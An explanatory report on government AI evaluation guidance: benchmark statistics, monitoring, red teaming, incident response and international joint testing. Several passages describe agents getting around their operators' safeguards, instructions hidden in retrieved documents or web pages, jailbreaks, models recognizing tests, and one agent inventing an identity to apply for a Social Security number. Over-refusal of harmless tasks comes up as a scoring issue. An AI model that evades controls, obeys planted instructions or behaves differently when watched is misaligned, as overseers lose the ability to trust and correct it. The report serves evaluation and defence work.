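Evaluators should also consider whether the model has already seen the questions. CAISI recommends *canary strings*, according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026). A canary string is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data, and its score may partly reflect memorization. Creators can also keep the questions private. Scale AI withheld the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, and one of its executives told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

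### Running the test

The second stage starts with the *protocol*, meaning all the procedures that could affect the score. Evaluators have to decide how to word the prompts, which tools the model may use, how many times it attempts each task, and how to grade the answers. CAISI's design principles include making results comparable across models, keeping the test close to real use, and controlling cost.

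These aims can conflict. Evaluators may give every model the same prompt to be fair, but one model may then do badly only because the prompt doesn't suit it. The International Network says evaluators should always grade every model in the same way, but may adapt the prompts if they want to know the most each model can do. Adapting prompts like this is the elicitation that NIST recommends in the misuse draft, and CAISI calls it "performance optimization" in 800-2. If evaluators adjust a test while running it, the Network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

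Comparing scores also requires knowing the budget each model had, because a model that can work longer on a problem will often do better. DCOD reports that one limit in the draft is 500,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), with input and output weighted. Evaluators should also record settings such as how much reasoning effort the model used.

Smith notes that the choice of whether to give the model internet access is especially important, because the model may find the answers online. A bank testing the model for real use might want to allow access, since its programmers have it, but would then have to make sure that the model wasn't just looking up a published list of the flaws.

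After that the evaluator runs the test, tracks the results and looks for bugs, some of which are in the benchmark itself. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the grading of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, so an AI agent that was confident and solved a task correctly could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

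Automated grading also needs checking, particularly when one language model grades another. The International Network recommends comparing the automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automating can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, even if they set out to measure something else.

### Reporting the result

In the third stage, CAISI asks evaluators to report a confidence interval or standard error with each score. According to Princeton University, the draft describes two sources of random variation. The model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, and a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. CAISI acknowledges that the calculation may omit other factors, such as prompt format.

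Evaluators should share the details of their method and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average. CAISI lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice. Transcripts can reveal problems that final scores do not. The Princeton researchers read agents' transcripts from τ-bench, with the help of a language model, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model they tested.

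The last practice is to qualify claims. The bank could say that a model found 75% of the flaws in a particular benchmark under particular settings, but it could not conclude from this that the model finds 75% of flaws in banking software, let alone that the bank's own software is safe.

### When a benchmark is the wrong test

CAISI says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. According to Smith's summary, they work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the evaluation is subjective, conditions keep changing or a person is involved. For example, a benchmark is suitable for testing whether a model can find a planted flaw in a program, because a computer can check the answer. It is much less suitable for judging whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere, or for finding out what a novice could do with a chatbot's help over several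 weeks.

This limit matters because many of the dangers in the misuse draft involve a person. A terrorist using a chatbot, for example, is part of a human-in-the-loop system, but a benchmark tests only the chatbot. In January, CAISI said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its successor, CAISSI, released a draft on uplift in November that covers one of those types.

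Benchmarks remain attractive because they cost little to run. NIST recommends them particularly for organizations short of time, expertise or resources, and most companies that buy AI are short of at least one of these.

NIST doesn't appear to have published a later version of 800-2. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. The International Network was still linking to the initial draft in July, and NIST's list of AI news in mid-November included neither a second draft nor a final version.

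### One score, two meanings

NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), is a finished research report from February 2026 by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It distinguishes two measures that evaluators often report as one number. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that could have been included.

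To illustrate the difference, suppose the bank's test has 200 tasks, and the model always solves the same 150 and always fails the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, with no margin of error, because another run would give the same result.

Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because another 200 tasks might have been easier or harder. If the tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Dividing by √200 gives about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of 75%, from about 69% to 81%.

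Running the same test again would not narrow this interval, because the bank would learn nothing new about the model. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the bank would need 800 tasks to halve it.

Suppose a second model has a 75% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Its average is the same, but all of its variation is within tasks. The general formula for the standard error is √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*), where *B* is the variance between tasks, *W* is the average variance within a task, *k* is the number of attempts at each task and *n* is the number of tasks. For the first model, *B* is 0.1875 and *W* is zero. For the second, *B* is zero and *W* is 0.1875, so extra attempts reduce the standard error a lot.

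| 95% interval around a score of 75% | Always solves the same 150 tasks | Solves any task 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 tasks, one attempt each | exactly 75% | 69% to 81% |
| These 200 tasks, ten attempts each | exactly 75% | 73% to 77% |
| Similar tasks, one attempt each | 69% to 81% | 69% to 81% |
| Similar tasks, ten attempts each | 69% to 81% | 73% to 77% |

After a single run, the bank couldn't tell which kind of model it had. The difference matters, as the Princeton researchers point out, because a company can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks. The bank could have its staff look for the kinds of flaw that the first model misses. It couldn't do this with the second model, but it could run that model several times on each program.

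The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model always solves 160 of the 200 tasks. It is exactly five points better on this benchmark, but how confident we can be that it is better at similar tasks depends on which of the 200 it solves. If it solves the same 150 and ten more, the 95% interval for its advantage is about 2 to 8 points. If the two models have only 120 solved tasks in common, the interval is about −3 to 13, so the rival could be worse. NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

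The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation by √*n*, can also make a result look less certain than it is. The interval it gives is too wide when the question is only how well a model does on a fixed benchmark. In the bank's case, it would give six points either way for a score that is known exactly.

### What generalized linear mixed models add

The formula above treats each AI model separately and uses only its average on each task. A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) is a kind of regression that can analyze the results of many AI models on many questions together. Statisticians in other fields have long used GLMMs, but few AI evaluators use them.

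In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

An AI model with an ability of 1.1 would have a 75% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, which is a difficulty of zero in the formula. Its chance would fall to about 29% on a question with a difficulty of 2. The method is "mixed" because it treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which lets the evaluator draw conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

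Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Evaluators can therefore sometimes get a more precise estimate from the same data.

The method also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty ratings had little relationship to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that what is hard for people may differ from what is hard for AI models, or that the ratings may be wrong even for people. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about judging a model's abilities by how hard a benchmark looks to a person.

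Another result resembles the bank's two models. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to check. These averages don't show that the results varied in different ways. Some table problems were much harder than others, while the logic problems were closer in difficulty but the models were less consistent on each one.

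GLMMs need more assumptions than simple averages, such as how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can check some of these, and a failed check may expose a fault in the benchmark. The assumption that the tasks are a random sample is harder to defend, and the bank's interval of 69% to 81% also depends on it. Nobody has a list of all possible security flaws from which to draw 200 at random. People who build benchmarks choose tasks that are available, interesting and easy to grade, and a bank's real flaws may be none of these. No statistical method can correct for this without information from outside the benchmark, so the interval understates the uncertainty about real work.

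### Monitoring and custom tests

NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is about what happens after release, when users do things that no benchmark included. CAISI published the report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, in March 2026, with one author from the Information Technology Laboratory. It surveys problems and gives no procedure to follow. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

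They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, such as whether people can understand the system
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and policies
- large-scale effects on people

Misuse makes up only half of one of the six categories. Among other problems, Rao and colleagues found that companies are reluctant to share information about incidents and that deceptive behavior by a model is hard to spot. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, including on how to monitor incidents.

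In August 2026 NIST opened a much broader framework for comment, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). Comments closed on October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the framework applies to all kinds of AI, including older statistical models. The document presents the framework as NIST's work and doesn't name CAISI or any other unit as the author.

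An organization uses the framework to design its own assessment. The framework has four stages, which Corporate Compliance Insights lists as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". In NIST's terms, the organization tests the system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to whatever it wants to measure. For example, a hospital considering an AI system for booking appointments could combine an automated test with a trial by receptionists and measure errors in both. Corporate Compliance Insights sees the emphasis on objectives as an attempt to stop evaluation from turning into a checklist. That seems fair, although such a flexible framework also makes it hard to compare one organization's results with another's.

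In July a different NIST unit, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a program to address the problem of leaked test questions by testing AI models on data their developers can't see. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests are for models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### Incidents before release

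In October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It contains ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. The practices cover incidents in which an AI agent undermines its operator's rules or controls without being instructed to, for instance by getting around a safeguard meant to keep it within its task.

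The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. According to Executive Gov, the technical steps range from watching for unexpected activity to shutting it down and confirming containment before agents resume work. The agencies also advise developers to notify the government. NIST's misuse draft had not named a government office to receive such reports.

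Unlike the misuse draft, this guidance addresses danger from the model's own behavior while the developer is still training or testing it. An agent that gets around its operator's controls is a clear example of "system autonomy", the risk that Lutnick left off the institute's list in 2025, so the guidance brings that subject back under a different name.

Guidance on AI incidents returned through cybersecurity. *America's AI Action Plan* had recommended adding AI to the government's existing doctrine for responding to incidents, and Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the recommendation in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop in May. The October practices draw on NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing models securely. Members of a NIST consortium's task group on agents gave feedback. Security staff at an AI company will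 recognize the five phases, which may make the advice easier to adopt than an unfamiliar safety procedure.

### What became of misuse

The Action Plan also explains much of the turn to measurement. NIST (2026) lists the tasks the plan gave the agency, including meetings at least twice a year on how to build AI evaluations and efforts to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Another task is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's general framework for AI risk. According to NIST, CAISI also agreed to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. 800-2 is useful for judging both whether such a product works and whether it is secure.

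CAISI still works on misuse. It cites the misuse draft in 800-2, and both DualChem and the November draft concern uplift. But these projects treat misuse as something to measure. DualChem's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but told FedScoop that they found no such pattern. That is valuable evidence about safeguards, but a developer still has to decide what to do about it. The misuse draft connects test results to a release decision, while the 800-2 procedure ends when the evaluator publishes a qualified result.

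## Guidance from institutes outside the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes mainly for companies that build the most capable models, as NIST does in its misuse draft. Japan and Singapore also write for the much larger number of businesses that build products on those models. Their guidance therefore covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that makes up an answer, as well as deliberate misuse.

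### The UK's principles and safety cases

In early 2025, shortly before it changed its name, the UK institute published a paper on testing safeguards against misuse. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which announced the paper, limits the term "safeguards" to technical interventions by frontier developers, such as filters, and so excludes clauses in the terms of service.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for an evaluation. The institute reasons that machine learning often advances faster once researchers agree on a clear problem and a way to measure success, and hopes the same will happen with safeguards. The institute also evaluates developers' safeguards itself.

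Developers need more than a test of safeguards to decide whether to release a model. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this problem with an example *safety case* for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In the earlier phishing example, the main claim might be that releasing the model will lead to at most 30 extra successful campaigns a year. It would rest on smaller claims about how many campaigns criminals run, how much the model raises their success rate, and how many of the extra successes the safeguards stop. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which is weakest. If someone later defeats the filter, the developer knows which part of the argument has failed. In its misuse draft, NIST asks developers to record why they think they have managed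 the risk. A safety case also presents that explanation in a form that others can check.

A developer may instead argue that its model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. UK AISI has explained how to write the part of a safety case that shows a system has no offensive hacking capabilities. Fewer developers will be able to use this argument as models improve, so the institute has good reason to be interested in safeguards.

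### Japan's two guides

Japan's institute has one guide on what to evaluate and another on how to attack a system. In version 1.01 of the first, Japan AISI listed ten "perspectives" for evaluation:

- toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Werner (2024) notes in a later update to *Japan AI Safety Institute Releases Comprehensive AI Safety Evaluation Guide* that the institute issued version 1.10 of the guide on March 28, 2025. The guide covers a much broader range of topics than the US misuse draft. Fairness is the clearest difference, since the British government has told its institute not to work on bias and the American institute has dropped civil rights from its list of risks.

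The second guide is Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024). The institute released version 1.00 in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025. It wrote the guide for companies that develop or provide AI systems, so that they can check their own protections from an attacker's point of view. The work has three stages, according to Japan AISI:

1. planning and preparation
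2. planning and conducting attacks
3. reporting and developing improvement plans

For version 1.10, the institute red-teamed a real system and described the procedure in detail. The system used *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning that it looks up documents before it answers, as an assistant might consult the staff handbook to answer employees' questions. An attacker could target the documents as well as the model, for example by hiding an instruction in one of them. The institute also published examples of the documents a red team should produce at each stage, which should help a company that has never run such an exercise.

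The last stage shows that the Japanese and American guidance have different purposes. NIST wants red-team results to help decide whether to release a model, while Japan AISI wants them to lead to a plan for fixing the system.

### Singapore's kit for applications

Singapore's guidance is about testing finished products built on large language models (LLMs). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. Singapore's AI safety institute is a separate body, the Digital Trust Centre.

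IMDA meant the starter kit for any business that develops or uses generative AI applications, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation*, which covered the 2025 draft. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four risks. Three can occur without an attack: hallucination (made-up facts), undesirable content and data disclosure. The fourth is vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

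The kit draws on a pilot that matched 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), which launched the pilot with IMDA, gave two reasons for testing applications as well as models. The acceptable error rate depends on the use and is lower for a clinical tool than for a customer service chatbot. Connecting a model to a company's data and software also adds places where something can go wrong.

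What to measure also depends on how the AI is used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers readers to the kit for an example in which a company uses AI to screen job applicants. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable and the tool selects ten people, all of them suitable. Its *precision*, the share of selected applicants who are suitable, is 100%. Its *recall*, the share of suitable applicants it selects, is 50%. An employer worried about missing good candidates would consider this a poor result, but one with time for only ten interviews might be satisfied.

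Singapore's safety institute has since written its own advice on testing whole systems, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. Singapore's institute advises testers to identify the relevant risks, build realistic test environments and representative datasets, and measure how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. It also advises them to grade with a combination of fixed rules, language models and people.

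### Three joint exercises

Members of the International Network have tried out some of these methods together. They ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. They were more interested in how to test than in the scores.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Institutes from eight countries and the EU, but not the US, tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). A third model judged the responses, and then people did.

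The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. Privacy was an exception, where English scored 8 to 14 percentage points below the best other language.

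The model acting as judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The most common reason was that a response began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when given a prompt about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model being tested explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this response because of the warning, but the human reviewers thought the details encouraged the user to go ahead.

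In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores for the third exercise, which tested agents. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. A third kind was harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

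The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The best results in the previous exercise were around 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't work the tools, and in English the agents failed about 30% of these tasks. A more capable agent might therefore score higher on them without being more careful. It might also score lower on the malicious tasks, because it would be better at completing them. Some agents noticed that the environment was fake, which is another reason to treat the pass rates with caution. One made up an identity and applied for a US Social Security number while describing the task as an exercise.

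In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, judging agents was harder than judging conversations. The two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average and were usually more lenient. The institute concluded that the models could not yet reliably replace human reviewers.

The other half of the exercise covered hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 tasks from another called Intercode. They changed one setting at a time to see how much each one affected the success rate.

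The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. On Cybench, one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million barely helped, so the model had probably been using its tokens on unproductive approaches. UK AISI warns that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit.

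Repeated attempts were more informative. On Intercode, each of the two models solved about half of the tasks on some attempts but not others (57% for one model and 49% for the other). A single attempt would not have shown this. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten.

*Temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. The published accounts differ on which one. Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse at high temperatures, while UK AISI names Model F. This is a small mistake, but it shows why evaluators should publish their settings and data.

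### What the Network now recommends

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it and made the UK its coordinator. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Two months later, the members listed eight areas of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several, such as setting a clear objective and reporting uncertainty, match the US draft on benchmarks. The members also want evaluators to check the quality of their results even when resources are short, report each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that policymakers can understand them. They also recommend considering how systems perform in different languages and cultures, a subject of both the second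 and third exercises.

The International Network's guide for outside testing firms followed in July 2026. It covers only existing automated tests, not red teaming, agents or uplift studies, so it omits much of what NIST and UK AISI recommend for dangerous capabilities. The Network's members plan to cover agents next.

The document is most useful on elicitation. Evaluators who adjust a prompt until a model does well on a set of questions may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the last set while tuning.

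This precaution makes the final score less precise. If the bank in the earlier example had 200 tasks, it might keep only 47 for the final score. The 95% interval around a score of 75% on similar tasks would then be about 63% to 87%, twice as wide as with all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. A bank with only 200 tasks would probably do better to tune on fewer of them.

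The Network also warns that two companies can offer the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. It recommends comparing a few results with published scores before running the full test. Evaluators should record whether the safeguards were on, and report any sign that the model recognized the test. A model may recognize the test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this.

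### What evaluators should disclose

Network members have since proposed answers to some of the open questions in the February list. France's institute, INESIA, wrote about testing with limited resources. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises first identifying the decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests that show whether heavier ones are worthwhile.

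Canada's institute addressed disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the country's innovation ministry (ISED). The paper advises all evaluators, including developers that test their own models, to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (including a confidence interval), and any conflict of interest, such as a testing firm being paid by the developer.

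The institute favors as much openness as possible, with three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous content, details of successful attacks that would help criminals, and a large share of their test questions, which developers could otherwise train on. The institute also suggests disclosing different amounts to different audiences. For example, the public might learn that a red team got past a filter, a government institute might receive the method, and the developer would get everything it needs to fix the flaw.

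### Selling in several countries

The table compares the main documents, with the US misuse draft for reference.

| Document | Risks covered | Model or application | Who tests, and how independently | What testers report or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US misuse draft, 2025 | Serious deliberate misuse | Mainly the model | Developer, with a red team preferably independent of it | Public transparency reports; incident reports |
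| UK AISI, principles and example safety case | Deliberate misuse | Frontier systems and their safeguards | Developers; the institute also runs its own tests | Evidence organized as an argument for safety |
| Japan AISI, red-teaming guide 1.10, 2025 | Misuse and inaccurate output | AI systems, including applications | Developers and providers, from an attacker's viewpoint | A report and an improvement plan |
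| IMDA, Starter Kit 1.0, 2026 | Four common application risks | Application | Businesses; the pilot used specialist firms | Results of tests for each risk |
| International Network, 2026 | Depends on the evaluator's objective | Model | Outside testing firms | Objective, settings and uncertainty |
| ISED, 2026 | Any | Either | Any evaluator, with conflicts of interest declared | Five minimum items, minus dangerous details |

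A company that sells an AI assistant in several of these countries could reuse much of its testing work. The Network, Canada's institute and Singapore's all want evaluators to start from a clear purpose or risk and to have people check automated grades. A red-team report written for Japan could serve as evidence in a British safety case. An independent red team would be sensible everywhere, because NIST recommends one and Canada's institute wants any ties to the developer disclosed.

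The differences in scope mostly mean extra work for the company. It can test for fairness in Japan and hallucination in Singapore without going against American or British advice. But a Singaporean customer could learn little from good misuse results about whether the assistant gives correct answers.

Some aims conflict. A company can improve its score on a misuse test by making the assistant refuse more requests, but refusing a harmless task counted as a failure in the third joint exercise. The company would need to report both how often the assistant complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, or a buyer could mistake an overcautious assistant for a safe one.

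The guidance also conflicts on how much to disclose. NIST encourages developers to publish their full analysis of hacking risks where possible, while Canada's institute would withhold anything that helps an attacker. The Network's members want others to be able to replicate a test, which is difficult if the evaluator has withheld most of the questions. Canada's idea of separate versions for different audiences is probably the best available compromise, although the public would have to trust results it can't check.

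A translated test may not be valid in another country. In the second joint exercise, Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese responses, including one to a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Vij and colleagues explain that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request would not have infringed copyright there.

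## How drafts are consulted on and revised

The US institute usually publishes its guidance as a draft and asks for comments, partly because outsiders can notice problems that its authors miss. NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse, has been through two rounds of comments since 2024 and still doesn't seem to be final.

### Two rounds on the misuse draft

US AISI released the first draft on July 26, 2024. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), this was the last of the 270 days that President Biden's executive order had allowed. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists August 8 as the date of the formal request for comments and September 9 as the end of the comment period.

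NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society submitted feedback. The number of submissions may be lower, because several people can sign one. For example, five researchers signed the comments from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. Several nonprofits that work on AI risk also commented, as did the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, in its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024).

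The second draft came out on January 15, 2025, 128 days after the first round closed. People could comment until March 15, by email or on the government's public comment website, under docket NIST-2025-0001. Five days into the round, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance. Some groups still commented, including the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, which sent its comments to NIST in March. The total number of comments for this round is unclear. NIST gave the first-round total when it released the second draft, and it has not released a third.

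NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Digital Policy Alert lists no event after the second round closed. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) that still describes the document as a draft, although the note gives its status as of August 2025. Neither source is conclusive, but both are consistent with NIST's own later references to the document as a draft.

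The change of administration is a likelier explanation for the delay than the comment process, since the institute lost its assignment and then turned to measurement. The comment process probably didn't cause the delay, because NIST took only about four months to deal with the first round and more than doubled the document's length in that time. More than twenty months have passed since the second round closed.

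### What NIST changed

The drafts have the same seven objectives in the same order, under slightly different titles. Most of the differences are in the recommendations and appendices.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match mitigations to capabilities, taking account of risk tolerance |
| Release decisions | Modify, delay or cancel a risky release | Modify or delay it |
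| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor among several |
| Marginal risk | One recommendation to compare the model with existing tools | Part of the document's scope |
| Open models | Consider when publishing the weights is appropriate | Consider releasing in stages |
| Supply chain | Brief mention of other organizations | A section on eight groups |
| Sharing records | With independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | With other developers and companies, to advance safety research |
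| Appendices | Glossary; safeguards | The same two, plus measurement, chemical and biological risk, and hacking |

The change to risk limits is one of the most important. In the first draft, NIST asked developers to decide and record what level of misuse risk was unacceptable. In the phishing example, a developer might have written down a limit of 30 extra successful campaigns a year. If it later predicted 45 from its own tests, anyone who had seen the limit would know that the developer had exceeded it. Under the second draft, the developer records how it chose its safeguards and why they should be enough. It still has to consider its risk tolerance, but it doesn't have to state a limit for each threat.

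NIST also weakened its advice on releases. The first draft included a practice headed "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed". In the second, NIST renamed it "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" and no longer listed canceling a release as an option. Developers who follow the new wording could still cancel a release, but critics can no longer cite NIST's advice to consider it.

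The revised advice on red teaming requires less proof. Under the first draft, a developer had to verify that a well-resourced red team had failed to achieve misuse before claiming that misuse was unlikely. Under the second, the developer should evaluate whether the team can succeed, but the draft does not specify what the developer must show before making that claim.

The wording became a little more tentative overall. The share of recommendations beginning with "Consider" rose from 22% (18 of 83) in the first draft to 28% (26 of 94) in the second. NIST also added "voluntary" to the opening sentence and said that organizations could meet the objectives in whatever way they thought appropriate and proportionate.

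Before the second draft, NIST had already asked developers to consider marginal risk when estimating the impact of misuse, by comparing a model's help with that of other tools. The second draft made marginal risk part of the scope, so the idea now applies to the whole document.

For *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, NIST shifted its guidance from whether to publish toward how to publish. In the first draft, the practice on release warned that sharing weights could significantly limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. NIST removed that warning from the practice, but an appendix still warns that publication is hard to reverse. NIST now suggests that developers first offer a model through their own servers to learn about its effects. It also suggests that developers who publish weights keep a channel for misuse reports and work with the websites that host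 their models.

NIST strengthened other parts of the guidance. It added a recommendation to test models routinely during training, which the first draft had proposed mainly for when forecasts were uncertain. It widened internal reporting channels to include the public and asked developers to compare their past risk predictions with what happened. In a new section on the supply chain, NIST gives outside auditors a role in setting standards and asks government agencies to study sensitive risks in classified settings.

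The appendices are the largest addition. The first draft told developers to measure dangerous capabilities but gave little detail on how. The second has five pages on what makes a good measurement task, sixteen on chemical and biological risk, and another appendix on hacking. A developer that thought the first draft too vague to use would find much more usable detail in the second, though its advice on what to do with the results is less firm.

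### Tracing changes to commenters

A US agency normally has to respond to significant comments on a binding regulation, but not on voluntary guidance. NIST credits the 70 experts collectively and doesn't name any of them in its list of changes, so outsiders have to compare each comment with the two drafts and guess whether it led to a change.

In its comments, SIIA asked the institute to provide technical guidance where it existed and to label practices "aspirational" where it didn't. The second draft fits the first request well, since its new appendices are technical guidance. NIST also said in a new footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully because the science isn't ready, but it did not label individual practices. It even changed its definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". SIIA seems to have got much of the substance of its request,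 though others may have asked for the same thing.

The link between comment and revision is less clear for the submission from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked NIST to reorganize the seven objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept the objectives as they were and added a diagram that places each one in the AI lifecycle. NIST may have added the diagram as a compromise with IAPS, or it may have done so anyway.

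Some requests had no visible effect. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, saw a need for future guidance on accidents and on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The second draft still excludes accidents. The October 2026 incident practices do cover agents that defy their operators, but they came two years later, after a series of real incidents, so MIRI's comment is unlikely to be the main cause.

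The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, claims more credit than any of these. In a short article, it says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", but it doesn't list them there, so readers have nothing specific to check against the drafts. The claim is plausible because the changes on open models are the kind that such a group would welcome, but the Alliance also has an interest in looking influential.

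The best-documented influence on the second draft is President Biden's national security memorandum, which came out between the two drafts and requested guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. NIST cites the memorandum in the second draft and says the draft covers a range of the topics the memorandum assigned. The new appendices on these risks may therefore be due more to the memorandum than to public comments, although commenters could have shaped what the appendices contain.

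### Other published guidance

CAISI used the same method for NIST AI 800-2, its draft on benchmarks, which anyone could comment on for 60 days in early 2026. The comments included both opinions and evidence, such as the grading errors that Princeton University researchers had found in τ-bench.

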